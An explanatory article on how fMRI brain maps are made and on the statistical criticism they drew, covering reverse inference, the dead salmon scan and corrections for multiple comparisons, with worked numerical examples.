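# The early boom in fMRI brain imaging and the statistical criticism that followed

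## What does an fMRI scan measure, and how does it become a map?

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen in a person's brain, which researchers use to work out which parts of the brain respond during a task. It needs no surgery and runs on the same kind of scanner that hospitals use for ordinary MRI pictures. It dates from the early 1990s and is best known for pictures of a grey brain with a few bright patches. From 2009 onwards, a series of papers argued that many of those patches resulted from faulty statistics. This criticism is now also relevant to interpretability, the research that explains a neural network's behaviour by studying its internal computation, because researchers there also search very large numbers of measurements for the few that matter.

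### Blood oxygen, with a delay

An fMRI scanner records a signal that varies partly with the oxygen in the blood, rather than detecting nerve cells firing. Its magnet lines up hydrogen nuclei in the brain, a radio pulse tips them over, and as they return to line they induce a current in a coil, which the scanner records as the signal. Haemoglobin, the molecule that carries oxygen in the blood, weakens this signal only after it has given up its oxygen, so the signal from a given spot depends partly on how much oxygen-poor blood is there. Researchers call this the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

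Active brain tissue usually gives a stronger signal, because the blood brings in more extra oxygen than the tissue uses. *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* (Koc, Rakowski and colleagues, 2026) puts the rise in local blood flow at 30 to 50% and the rise in oxygen use at only 10 to 15%. The surplus oxygen raises the signal by roughly 0.6 to 0.8%. The rest of the analysis is meant to detect this small change in a noisy recording.

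The change also lags behind the nerve activity. According to Lindquist (2008), in *The Statistical Analysis of fMRI Data*, the signal starts to rise about two seconds after the nerve cells become active and peaks five to eight seconds after their activity peaks. Koc and colleagues put the peak at four to six seconds. The signal then falls below its starting level and, according to Soares, Magalhães and colleagues (2016), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, does not settle until 25 to 30 seconds after the stimulus. Nerve cells work in tens of milliseconds, so fMRI is a poor tool for finding the order of quick mental steps.

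Most analyses assume one standard shape for this delayed curve, although the real shape differs between people and between brain regions. It can even differ within one small spot. *BOLD response delays represent local cortical processing* (Proulx and Farivar, 2026) cites several studies in which the stimulus or the task altered the shape. Researchers also disagree about what sort of nerve-cell activity the BOLD signal mainly reflects.

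### From the scanner to a clean set of numbers

The scanner records the brain as a grid of small blocks called voxels (short for "volumetric pixels"), with one signal value for each. Vul, Harris and colleagues, in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, give the usual range as 40,000 to 500,000 voxels per image, each covering between 1 and 125 cubic millimetres of tissue. Even the smallest voxel contains a great many nerve cells. The scanner takes a new image every two or three seconds. Lindquist describes a typical grid of 64 by 64 by 30, or 122,880 voxels. At one image every two seconds, a ten-minute scan produces 300 images, or nearly 37 million values from one person. Many of those voxels lie outside the brain, and researchers can leave them out of the analysis.

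The scan records one number for each voxel every two seconds for ten minutes, and these numbers can be plotted as a line. The analysis tests, for each voxel, whether that line rises and falls in step with what the person was doing.

The person in the scanner usually alternates between two tasks. One task alone would not be informative, because nearly any task engages most of the brain. Someone reading words, for example, uses the visual cortex to see them and the motor cortex to press a button. So the experimenter adds a control task that makes the same demands except the one being studied. In an example from Vul and colleagues, task A is reading words and task B is looking at non-language patterns. The contrast is the difference in signal between the two. Any other difference between the tasks, such as difficulty or boredom, also affects the contrast, so its quality depends on the control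 task. Experimenters often present each task in blocks, commonly of 15 to 30 seconds, which gives the slow blood response time to build up.

Before any testing, software cleans the images. It shifts each voxel's line slightly in time, because the scanner records the brain slice by slice and the last slice comes almost two seconds after the first. It also corrects for head movement by sliding and rotating each image to match a reference image. If the head moved too much, the researchers may discard that person's data.

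Next, the software aligns each brain to a standard template. People's brains differ in size and shape, and a group analysis needs a given voxel to fall in the same structure in everyone. The software stretches and squeezes each brain to fit the template, though the fit is never exact. Most studies use either the Talairach brain, which comes from one person, or one of the Montreal Neurological Institute templates, which average the scans of many people.

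Smoothing, the last of the cleaning steps, replaces each voxel's value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, with closer neighbours counting more. For group studies, Soares and colleagues give a typical blur width of 5 to 10 millimetres. Averaging cancels some random noise and makes the remaining mismatches between people's anatomy matter less. It also makes the data better suited to the mathematics that many studies later use to correct for testing so many voxels. But small active spots can fade into their surroundings, and the peak of a larger one can move. Neighbouring voxels also become more alike, so random noise forms blobs that look rather like brain regions, which matters for the tests on clusters of voxels.

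### One voxel, worked through

The standard analysis fits the same equation to every voxel separately:

y = Xb + e

Here y is the voxel's line, with one value per image. X is a table with one row per image and one column for each thing that might affect the signal. The software builds the column for task A by running the task's on-off timing through the standard delayed curve, which gives the BOLD signal expected from a voxel that responds to A. Other columns usually cover slow drift in the scanner and the person's head movements. Each column has an unknown b value, which measures how strongly the voxel's signal follows that column. The remainder, e, is the part of the signal that the columns don't explain.

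This example uses invented numbers for one voxel in eight images, all taken late enough in their blocks for the blood response to have levelled off. The two task columns therefore contain only ones and zeros, and the best-fitting b for each task is the voxel's average signal during that task, in the scanner's arbitrary units.

| Image | Task | Signal (y) | Fitted value (Xb) | Remainder (e) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
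| 1 | A | 1006 | 1007 | −1 |
| 2 | A | 1010 | 1007 | 3 |
| 3 | B | 1001 | 1001 | 0 |
| 4 | B | 1003 | 1001 | 2 |
| 5 | A | 1004 | 1007 | −3 |
| 6 | A | 1008 | 1007 | 1 |
| 7 | B | 999 | 1001 | −2 |
| 8 | B | 1001 | 1001 | 0 |

So b is 1007 for task A and 1001 for task B, and the contrast, A minus B, is 6 units, or about 0.6% of the signal. Whether 6 is large depends on how much the voxel's signal varies regardless of the task, which the remainders measure. Their squares add up to 28. Dividing by 6 (eight images minus the two b values) gives a noise variance of about 4.67. The uncertainty of a difference between two averages of four images each is then √(4.67 × (1/4 + 1/4)), or about 1.53. The t value is the contrast divided by its uncertainty, 6 / 1.53, or roughly 3.9.

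Researchers compare t with the values they would expect under the null hypothesis, the assumption that the effect is zero. Here, that means the voxel responds equally to A and B. The p value is the probability of getting a t at least this far from zero if the null hypothesis and every other assumption in the calculation were true. For this voxel, it is about 0.008. If p is below a cut-off that the researchers fixed in advance, they call the result significant. A false positive is a result called significant when there is no real effect.

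The phrase "every other assumption" is important, as Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*. A small p value is a sign that the data fit the whole set of assumptions badly, but it does not identify which one is wrong. The toy calculation assumed, for instance, that the noise in one image is unrelated to the noise in the next. In real fMRI, noise from breathing, heartbeat and scanner drift carries over from image to image, so 300 images hold less information than 300 independent measurements would. An analysis that ignores this tends to produce t values that are too large. Lindquist models the carry-over explicitly. He also remarks that the vast majority of fMRI studies did not check whether the model fitted the data at all.

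### From one person to a group

A result from one person describes only that person, so the analysis needs a second stage to draw conclusions about people in general. This stage takes each participant's contrast at the voxel and tests whether the average across participants differs from zero. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that eight people have contrasts of 6, 2, 5, −1, 4, 3, 7 and 2. The average is 3.5, with an uncertainty of about 0.91 based on the spread between people. The t value happens to be 3.9 again, and p is about 0.006.

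Most of the relevant noise now comes from real differences between people. Longer scans make each person's measurement more precise but don't reduce those differences. Only scanning more people reduces their effect on the result, and Lindquist gives the usual number of participants as 10 to 40.

This voxel easily passes a cut-off of 0.05, the convention in much of science. It fails at 0.001, which Soares and colleagues report was commonly used at each voxel in early fMRI studies. Researchers use a stricter cut-off because, with 100,000 voxels to test, even a rare fluke turns up many times, and they have since developed formal corrections for this. But a stricter cut-off also lowers statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect.

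Power is the probability that a test will come out significant if there is a real effect of a given size. Suppose the true average in the invented example is 3.5 and people in general vary as much as these eight do. A study of eight people with a cut-off of 0.001 would then detect the effect only about 22% of the time, while a study of sixteen would detect it nearly 90% of the time. Soares and colleagues describe low power as common in fMRI studies, because the studies test so many voxels in so few people.

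A study with low power misses real effects, and a larger share of the effects it reports are false. If 100 of 10,000 voxels have a real effect like the one above, a study with eight people and a cut-off of 0.001 finds about 22 of them. About ten of the other 9,900 voxels pass by luck, so nearly a third of the significant voxels are false positives. The chance that a given finding is false depends on the study's power and the number of real effects as well as on the cut-off, though people often mistake the cut-off for that chance. Nobody knows the number of real effects beforehand.

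### What the colours leave out

The software now has a t value for every voxel. To make the picture, called a thresholded map, it colours the voxels that pass the cut-off, brighter for larger t values, and lays them over a sharper anatomical scan in grey. The colour usually stands for t, so it shows the strength of the evidence, not the size of the response. A tiny but very steady difference can appear brighter than a large one that varies from person to person.

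Readers tend to misinterpret the grey areas of a map. A grey area failed the test, but that does not show it was inactive. In the invented group, seven people out of eight had a stronger signal during task A, yet at the 0.001 cut-off the voxel would be as grey as one with no response. Greenland and colleagues point out more generally that a p value above the cut-off is compatible with no effect and also with many nonzero effects, some of them possibly large.

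*Go Figure* (Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) shows how much an ordinary threshold can hide. The paper uses group data from a Flanker task, in which people respond to a central symbol and try to ignore the ones beside it. In the brain slice it displays, the thresholded map has a single coloured patch, in a groove of the right parietal lobe towards the back of the head, which makes it look as if only this region, and only the right side, is involved. When the weaker values were faded instead of deleted, a fairly symmetrical pattern appeared across much of the brain. The paper also compares the real result with three other possible ones, including a response on the right only and a pattern that was probably noise. With the ordinary threshold, all four looked identical.

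A coloured patch on the right side of a brain map and grey on the left do not establish that the right side responded more. That claim requires a direct test of the difference between the two sides, which a thresholded map does not include. Comparing two studies by eye has the same problem. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if an effect is real and two studies each have 80% power to detect it, there is about a one in three chance that one result will be significant and the other will not. The two studies' maps would then appear to contradict each other.

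Taylor and colleagues want journals to print the faded version as standard, with outlines around the areas that pass. The faint areas are still weak evidence, and treating each one as a discovery would bring back the false positives that the threshold is meant to exclude. But they seem useful as context for the strong areas, and software to draw them is now widely available. According to *Seeing more than the Tip of the Iceberg* (2024), only a minority of fMRI articles include maps that show the weaker values, though this is its authors' impression and not a count.

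## Why did brain imaging spread so fast, and what was claimed for it?

Brain maps made with fMRI were new in 1992. By 2007 they were common enough that a research team used them in *The New York Times* to interpret swing voters' feelings about presidential candidates. The method spread mostly for practical reasons. Its public reputation also owed a lot to claims about thoughts and feelings, and much of the reasoning behind those claims was weak.

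### From rodents to people

In 1990 Seiji Ogawa and colleagues scanned rodents in a very strong magnet while varying the oxygen the animals breathed. As the oxygen fell, a map of blood flow appeared in the images, according to *Clustering Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging Time Series in Glioblastoma Characterization*. To check the cause, the team also scanned test tubes of oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood.

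Nobody yet knew how the signal would change when part of the brain became more active. Ogawa's group guessed that an active region would look darker because it would use more oxygen. Experiments on people showed that it looked brighter, as *What has vision science taught us about functional MRI?* recounts.

In 1991 Belliveau presented the first functional MRI results in people at a conference in San Francisco. His method relied on a contrast medium, a substance that makes blood show up in the scan. Within months, groups in Boston and Minnesota had independently detected the BOLD signal in people without using a contrast medium. *Functional MRI in Radiology* credits Kwong, Turner and others with the first convincing published data, in 1992. They flashed lights at volunteers and measured a signal increase of about 2% in the visual cortex. Several other groups published similar findings that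 year.

### Why laboratories switched

Most researchers who imaged the working brain at that time used positron emission tomography (PET). For a PET scan, staff inject a radioactive tracer, the blood carries more of it to active tissue, and the scanner detects the radiation. The dose limits how often they can scan one person. The usual tracer for blood flow, oxygen-15, also loses half its radioactivity about every two minutes, so the hospital needs a particle accelerator close by to make it. fMRI needs no radioactive tracer because it relies on the haemoglobin already in the blood, so a volunteer can do hundreds of trials in one session and return for further sessions.

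Free software removed another obstacle. Karl Friston, in London, released Statistical Parametric Mapping (SPM) in 1991 for PET data, and later versions handled fMRI. Robert Cox, at the Medical College of Wisconsin, released AFNI (Analysis of Functional NeuroImages) in 1994, and a group at Oxford released FSL (the FMRIB Software Library) in 2000. All three can run the whole analysis, from cleaning the images to colouring the result. A psychologist could now make a brain map without being able to derive the statistics behind it. Even so, *Trawling the brain* (Science News, 2009) reported that some researchers handed the analysis to specialists. Hal Pashler, a psychologist and critic of the field's methods, told the magazine that the analysis was "hellishly complicated".

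In *What we can do and what we cannot do with fMRI* (2008), Nikos Logothetis, a neuroscientist who studies the BOLD signal, counted more than 19,000 fMRI papers. The number published rose from four in 1992 to about eight a day by 2007.

### What the early studies claimed

By 2009, according to Science News, researchers had claimed to find the brain regions behind musical ability, schadenfreude, fairness, tennis skill and a taste for Coca-Cola or Pepsi. Social neuroscience, which applies brain imaging to emotion, personality and dealings with other people, was especially successful at publishing in the leading journals. Some of its papers reported remarkably high correlations between brain activity and personality scores, which the "voodoo correlations" paper later criticized.

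Two studies show how different the claims could be. In a 2006 *Nature* paper, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues scanned 14 people who chose repeatedly between four slot machines with drifting payoffs. They fitted a mathematical model to the choices and used it to label each one as exploiting the machine that seemed best or exploring another. Two regions, the frontopolar cortex and the intraparietal sulcus, were more active during exploration. The evidence that people were exploring came from their choices, so the scans were needed only to show what the brain did at those moments.

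In a 2001 study published in *Science*, Joshua Greene and colleagues scanned people as they considered moral dilemmas. Some dilemmas were "personal", such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save several others, and some were impersonal. Several brain regions responded differently to the two kinds, and the researchers concluded that emotion played a larger part in the personal ones. They used the scans as evidence of emotion, so their conclusion depended on what activity in those regions means.

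### Reverse inference

Greene inferred that a mental process took place because a brain region was active, which is called reverse inference. Russell Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), described an "epidemic" of it in the discussion sections of fMRI papers, including his own. One of his examples is a PET study in which people could punish cheats in an economic game. The dorsal striatum became active, and because other studies had found it active during rewards, the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. In another example, an fMRI study of rats, researchers concluded that "pup suckling is more rewarding than cocaine".

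The inference is not logically valid. If reward always activates the striatum, it does not follow that an active striatum always means reward. Science News compares it to concluding that a crying baby must be hungry, when the baby may be tired or frightened. But crying is still some evidence of hunger, and Poldrack wanted to know how much evidence a brain region gives. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, answers that:

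P(X | Z) = P(Z | X) × P(X) / [P(Z | X) × P(X) + P(Z | not X) × P(not X)]

X stands for the mental process and Z for activity in the region. P(X | Z) is the probability that the process took place given that the region was active, which is what the researcher wants to know. P(X) is the prior, the probability of the process before anyone looks at the scan. P(Z | X) is how often the region is active when the process takes place, and P(Z | not X) is how often it is active when the process does not.

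Poldrack estimated them for Broca's area, a part of the left frontal lobe best known for its role in language. He used BrainMap, a database that in September 2005 held 3,222 experimental comparisons from 749 papers, and counted how many of the comparisons reported activity inside a cube 20 millimetres wide.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activity in the cube | 166 | 199 |
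| No activity in the cube | 703 | 2,154 |

The cube was active in 166 of the 869 language comparisons (19.1%) and in 199 of the 2,353 others (8.5%). If the researcher starts with a prior probability of 50% that language was involved, then under the rule, activity in the cube raises it to 0.191 × 0.5 / (0.191 × 0.5 + 0.085 × 0.5), or about 69%.

Dividing 19.1% by 8.5% gives a Bayes factor of about 2.3, which is how much the evidence multiplies the odds that the process was involved. By a common convention, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is moderate and anything above 10 is strong. So activity in one of the brain's best-known regions was weak evidence for the process it is best known for.

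A prior of 0.5 is also generous. Researchers mostly turn to reverse inference when the task was not designed to engage the process, and then the prior should be low. The size of the region matters too. Poldrack repeated the calculation for cubes of several widths, and his Bayes factors imply these probabilities:

| Width of cube | Bayes factor | From a prior of 50% | From a prior of 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
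| 4 mm | 4.5 | 82% | 33% |
| 12 mm | 2.4 | 71% | 21% |
| 20 mm | 2.3 | 69% | 20% |
| 40 mm | 1.7 | 63% | 16% |

Broca's area, as researchers often define it, has about the volume of a 28-millimetre cube, so a typical claim about it would fall towards the bottom of the table.

These figures are rough because BrainMap sorted experiments into broad categories such as "language" and "attention", while researchers usually want to infer something narrower. The papers in a database may also be a biased selection. Poldrack still recommended reverse inference as a source of hypotheses, and he thought other evidence could strengthen it. Greene's team, for instance, had also timed people's answers. In personal dilemmas, people took longer to call an action appropriate than to call it inappropriate, and in impersonal dilemmas the pattern reversed. The team read the delay in personal dilemmas as a sign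 of emotional conflict, which gave their conclusion some support beyond the brain images.

### Voters, telephones and lies

*This Is Your Brain on Politics* (Iacoboni, Freedman and colleagues, 2007) appeared in the *New York Times* the year after Poldrack's paper. It described scans of 20 swing voters who looked at photographs and videos of the presidential candidates. Three of the seven authors worked for a private company, FKF Applied Research. The team took amygdala activity as a sign of anxiety and insula activity as a sign of disgust, in this case at John Edwards. Voters who disliked Hillary Clinton had an active anterior cingulate cortex, which the team linked to inner conflict. They wrote that these voters seemed to be "battling unacknowledged impulses to like Mrs. Clinton".

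The voters had also filled in questionnaires, which could have served as a check on the scans. But when the two disagreed, the authors tended to side with the scans, an approach that left no way for the voters' answers to count against the interpretation. For example, photographs of Fred Thompson activated regions that the authors associated with empathy. The voters' answers showed no such connection, but the authors still suggested it might give him an advantage.

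Seventeen neuroscientists, including Poldrack, replied in the newspaper three days later. They objected that most regions take part in many mental states. The amygdala, for example, also responds to arousal and to positive emotions. They also complained that the study had apparently not been peer reviewed and that the article gave too little detail for anyone to judge the study. Poldrack's *Inferring mental states from neuroimaging data* reproduces their letter in full. Bioethics Today's *Swing voters in the scanner* quotes Martha Farah, a neuroscientist who writes on the ethics of the field, comparing scattered spots of activation to tea leaves.

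Iacoboni told Science News, in defence of reverse inference, that it is valuable as long as readers understand that it is probabilistic. Poldrack's own analysis supports this point, but the article gave no probabilities, and some of its inferences were weak. According to *When fixing problems kills personal development*, researchers often interpreted anterior cingulate activity as a sign of mental conflict, partly because so many tasks activate the area. Later work showed that effort alone activates it. The paper also rejects the view, which it traces to Poldrack's influence, that every reverse inference is invalid.

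In the article, Barack Obama and John McCain were the least impressive candidates, having provoked no strong reactions in the scanner. Each won his party's nomination the following year. This is a poor test of the study, because its twenty swing voters were not a sample of primary voters, but the nominations did not help the study's reputation.

The same newspaper printed a similar claim in 2011. Martin Lindstrom reported that 16 young people who heard and saw a ringing iPhone showed activity in the insula, and he concluded that they loved their phones. Poldrack and 44 other neuroscientists replied that the insula is active in as many as a third of all imaging studies, and that in studies of decision making it is associated more with negative emotions than with positive ones.

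Two American companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, tried to sell lie detection based on reverse inference. In a typical laboratory study, volunteers lied on instruction about something trivial, such as a playing card, and researchers compared their scans with those from truthful answers. Parts of the frontal lobes were more active during lies, but they are also more active during many other demanding tasks. The volunteers' situation was also very different from that of a defendant who fears prison.

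Two American courts refused to admit fMRI lie-detection scans as evidence in 2010. In Tennessee, Lorne Semrau, a psychologist on trial for healthcare fraud, offered scans by the company Cephos as evidence of his honesty. Cephos had scanned him three times, and two results favoured him while one suggested that he was lying. The magistrate judge recommended excluding the evidence, partly because nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory and partly because scientists did not generally accept it. The court excluded the scans, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2012. In the other case, a judge in Brooklyn refused to admit a Cephos scan because it is the jury's job to decide whether a witness is truthful.

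### Do brain scans make bad arguments persuasive?

Critics worried that brain scans would convince people even when the reasoning was unsound. Weisberg, Keil and colleagues tested this for written neuroscience in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). People read short descriptions of psychological findings, each with an explanation that was either good or merely restated the finding, and rated how satisfying the explanation was. Half the explanations also contained a phrase about the brain that added nothing, such as a remark that scans pointed to "frontal lobe brain circuitry".

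The team ran the test on 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among novices and students but not among experts. The experts liked good explanations less when they contained the irrelevant neuroscience.

In the first experiment of McCabe and Castel's *Seeing is believing* (2007), 156 students read three invented news articles with faulty reasoning. One article made the faulty reverse inference that watching television improves mathematical ability because watching television and doing mathematics both engage the temporal lobe. Each student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with no picture, and rated on a four-point scale whether the reasoning made sense. Articles with a brain image received the highest ratings.

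In the second experiment, 128 students rated articles with a brain image higher than articles with an equally complex coloured map of activity that looked less like a brain. McCabe and Castel treated this difference as significant, but their t value of 1.85 corresponds to a two-sided p of about 0.07. The difference is significant at the usual 0.05 level only in a one-sided test.

In the third experiment, 108 students read a BBC story, "Brain Scans Can Detect Criminals". Those who saw a brain image agreed more strongly that scans can work as a lie detector. The image did not affect whether they thought the headline was a good summary. McCabe and Castel described their effects as small to medium, but other writers cited them as proof that brain images mislead people.

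Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, tried to build on this result but could not reproduce it. They then ran ten experiments with the BBC story and 1,971 people, some online and some on paper. Half of the experiments included a passage in which experts criticised the claim. Only one experiment, with 68 people, gave a significant difference (p = 0.048). When the team pooled their data with the original results, a brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 points in the original study.

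The same team also repeated Weisberg's experiment five times, with about 800 people in total, and found the effect again. Combined with the original data, the results showed that irrelevant neuroscience text raised ratings of bad explanations by 0.40 points on a seven-point scale, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.57. The picture may have added little to the BBC story because the story was already full of neuroscience. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) similarly found, in one of their experiments with college students, that irrelevant neuroscience text made explanations more appealing and that fMRI pictures added nothing further.

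The text has a real but modest effect, which depends on the reader. For *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (2024), Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues collected online ratings from 430 people. Irrelevant neuroscience raised an explanation's ratings mainly among readers with little scientific training, while the most expert readers rated such explanations lower. The researchers had also given one of Weisberg's items to biology and biochemistry students in Göttingen nearly every year from 2008 to 2022. Across 887 students, the irrelevant sentence lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to 2. Results varied considerably between year groups, some of which had only about 50 students, and a clear pattern emerged only after about 400 ratings.

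## What did scanning a dead salmon show?

The claims about swing voters and lie detection assumed that the coloured regions on a map had really responded to the task. In June 2009 Craig Bennett, then a postdoctoral psychologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, presented a conference poster in which an ordinary analysis put a coloured patch in the brain of a dead salmon. The patch appeared because an analysis that tests thousands of voxels without correcting for the number of tests will almost always find some that seem active by chance.

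### The scan

The data dated from 2005, when Bennett was helping to develop scanning procedures at Dartmouth College and his group wanted a test object with more contrast and texture than the usual balloon of mineral oil. According to Scientific American's *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, they tried a pumpkin and a supermarket hen before they bought a whole salmon. Bennett returned to the data in 2008 while preparing a presentation on false positives. He told Live Science, in *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, that most of the conference's reviewers took the poster for a student prank.

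Bennett, Baird and colleagues presented the scan in a poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, and a paper with almost the same title followed in 2010. The salmon weighed 3.8 pounds and "was not alive at the time of scanning". The team showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. According to Science News, one photograph showed a girl triumphant after a somersault, another showed a waiter who had just dropped a plate, and a scientist read the instructions aloud. The team later gave the same task to human volunteers.

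In the paper's version of the task, each ten-second block of photographs was followed by twelve seconds of rest, and the scanner took 140 images in just under six minutes. (The poster has fewer photographs, each shown for longer, but the same results.) For the standard analysis, the team corrected for movement, smoothed the images with a blur width of 8 millimetres and fitted the usual equation to each voxel. They skipped the alignment to a template because there is no standard template for a salmon brain. They then looked for voxels with a stronger signal during the photographs than during rest, using a significance cut-off of 0.001 at each voxel and counting only patches of at least three voxels.

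Of the 8,064 voxels searched, 16 passed the uncorrected test. One cluster of 81 cubic millimetres lay in the brain cavity and a smaller one in the spinal cord. The team then repeated the test with two standard corrections for the number of voxels, and nothing passed, even when they loosened the corrected cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.25. They wrote that either they had made "a rather amazing discovery in terms of post-mortem ichthyological cognition" or something was wrong with the uncorrected approach.

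### How many flukes to expect

If a voxel has no real response and the assumptions of the test hold, the voxel still has probability a of being significant at cut-off a. The expected number of false positives among m such voxels is therefore m × a.

Multiplying the salmon's 8,064 voxels by the cut-off of 0.001 gives about 8 expected false positives. Bennett and colleagues put a typical human scan at 130,000 voxels, which would give 130 false positives at the same cut-off. *Evaluating Alternative Correction Methods for Multiple Comparison in Functional Neuroimaging Research* (Han, Glenn and Dawson, 2019) gives the example of a standard template with 902,629 voxels, where the usual scientific cut-off of 0.05 would produce about 45,000.

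The chance of getting at least one false positive takes another step to work out. One test avoids a false positive with probability 1 − a. If the m tests are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the others, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − a)^m. The chance of at least one false positive is then

1 − (1 − a)^m

This is the familywise error rate, the "family" being the whole set of tests. At a cut-off of 0.001 it grows quickly:

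| Voxels tested (m) | Expected false positives | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 8,064 (the salmon) | 8 | 99.97% |
| 130,000 (a typical human scan) | 130 | practically 100% |

The salmon had 16 significant voxels, twice the number expected by chance. If the voxels were independent, chance would produce 16 or more less than 1% of the time. But smoothing makes false positives cluster, so the total can be far above average in one scan and zero in the next. The team also ignored the carry-over of noise between images, which tends to inflate t values. Either effect could explain the surplus, and a single scan can't show which one did.

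### Bonferroni's correction

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value cut-off by the number of tests. To keep the familywise error rate at 0.05 over 130,000 voxels, each voxel needs a p-value below 0.05/130,000, or about 0.00000038. The expected number of false positives is then 0.05, and the chance of at least one can't exceed that number, even if the tests aren't independent. For the salmon, the correction would raise the required t value from 3.15 to about 4.5.

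Dividing by the number of voxels usually makes the cut-off stricter than necessary in brain images, because neighbouring voxels have similar values. As an extreme case, suppose the 130,000 voxels came in blocks of ten, and all ten in a block always had identical values. The scan would then have only 13,000 different tests, so dividing by 13,000 would be enough. Dividing by 130,000 would make the cut-off ten times too strict, and the real familywise error rate would be about 0.5% instead of 5%. Real neighbours are similar rather than identical, so the cut-off is less excessive, but it still rejects some real responses unnecessarily.

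Brain researchers therefore mostly use methods that take the similarity into account. Lindquist names random field theory as the most popular way of controlling the familywise error rate in fMRI. This method estimates how smooth the map is and calculates how often pure noise of that smoothness would cross a given cut-off anywhere in the map. It measures the map in resels (resolution elements), whose number is roughly the number of independent tests. The salmon team used it for one of their two corrections.

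Another option is a permutation test. To compare two groups, the software shuffles the group labels thousands of times, makes a new map each time and records the highest t value in it. The cut-off is the value that only 5% of these highest values exceed. The shuffled maps are about as smooth as the real one, so researchers don't have to estimate the smoothness separately.

### Accepting a known share of errors

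A researcher with 200 significant voxels may accept a few false positives. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, and Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a simple procedure for controlling it in 1995. Genovese, Lazar and Nichols applied it to brain imaging in *Thresholding of statistical maps in functional neuroimaging using the false discovery rate*, arguing that corrections like Bonferroni's tend to miss too many real effects there.

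To hold the rate at 0.05, the researcher sorts the p values from smallest to largest and gives each one a limit equal to its rank, divided by the number of tests, times 0.05. The next step is to find the last p value in the list that is at or below its own limit. That result and every result above it count as significant. Here is the procedure for ten invented p values:

| Rank | p value | Limit | At or below its limit? |
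| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | no |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | yes |
| 5 | 0.022 | 0.025 | yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | no |
| 7 | 0.090 | 0.035 | no |
| 8 | 0.270 | 0.040 | no |
| 9 | 0.480 | 0.045 | no |
| 10 | 0.810 | 0.050 | no |

The last "yes" is at rank 5, so the first five results are significant, including the third, which had a p-value above its own limit. An uncorrected cut-off of 0.05 would have accepted six results, and the Bonferroni correction, with a limit of 0.005 for each of the ten, would have accepted only two.

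The limits come from a rough estimate of the share of false positives. If the researcher accepts every p-value up to 0.022, ten tests with no real effect would give 10 × 0.022, or 0.22, false positives on average. Five results passed, so the estimated share is 0.22/5, or 4.4%. Including the sixth result would raise it to 0.41/6, or 6.8%, which is too high.

The 5% is an average over many studies, so the share of false results in a single map can be higher or lower. Lindquist notes that the similarity between neighbouring voxels matters here too, because the original proof assumed independent tests. In 2001 Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli extended the proof to tests that are positively related in a particular way, which plausibly describes smoothed brain data. In a dead fish the two error rates are equal, because every positive result is false, so even one makes the share of false results 100%.

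### What correction costs

Stricter tests miss more real effects. Bennett, Wolford and Miller (2009), in *The principled control of false positives in neuroimaging*, illustrate this with a simulated image of 100 by 100 pixels, which has a real signal in a central square of 50 by 50 and random noise everywhere. They report the power of each method, and the approximate pixel counts follow from it:

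| Method | Power | Real pixels found (of 2,500) | False positives (of 7,500) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrected, p < 0.05 | 0.80 | 2,000 | about 375 |
| False discovery rate of 0.05 | 0.54 | 1,350 | about 70 |
| Bonferroni, familywise rate of 0.05 | 0.16 | 400 | 0 |

The Bonferroni correction removes every false positive in the image but also loses five-sixths of the signal. Controlling the false discovery rate works well partly because a quarter of the image is real signal. With less signal, the thresholds would be stricter and the procedure would detect a smaller share of it.

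Researchers can't directly count false positives in real brain scans because they don't know the true effects. *Improving power in functional magnetic resonance imaging by moving beyond cluster-level inference* instead compares results from 80 people with reference maps of the effects, for connections between brain regions in seven tasks. Corrected methods produced at most one false positive for every 100 true positives, and methods that control the familywise error rate produced the fewest. But this comparison counts a result as false only if the effect is in the wrong direction. When the researchers treated small effects as zero, false positives rose to as many as 3.1% of all connections.

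### How many studies skipped it

By 2008, every major fMRI software package could correct for the number of statistical tests. Bennett and colleagues checked that year's fMRI papers in five journals and found that 143 of 490 (29%) had not made this correction. The share without it ranged from about a quarter in *Human Brain Mapping* and *NeuroImage* to 40% in *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience*, though the last figure comes from only 25 papers. At a poster session they surveyed, 33 of 42 researchers had used no correction.

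Most of these researchers did take some precaution, using a cut-off between 0.001 and 0.005 and ignoring any cluster smaller than a fixed size, usually between 6 and 20 voxels. This is sensible because noise is less likely than a real response to produce a large cluster. But the right minimum size depends on the number of voxels and the smoothness of the data. Bennett, Wolford and Miller give two examples from 2008 in which researchers calculated it properly and got 10 voxels in one case and 81 in the other.

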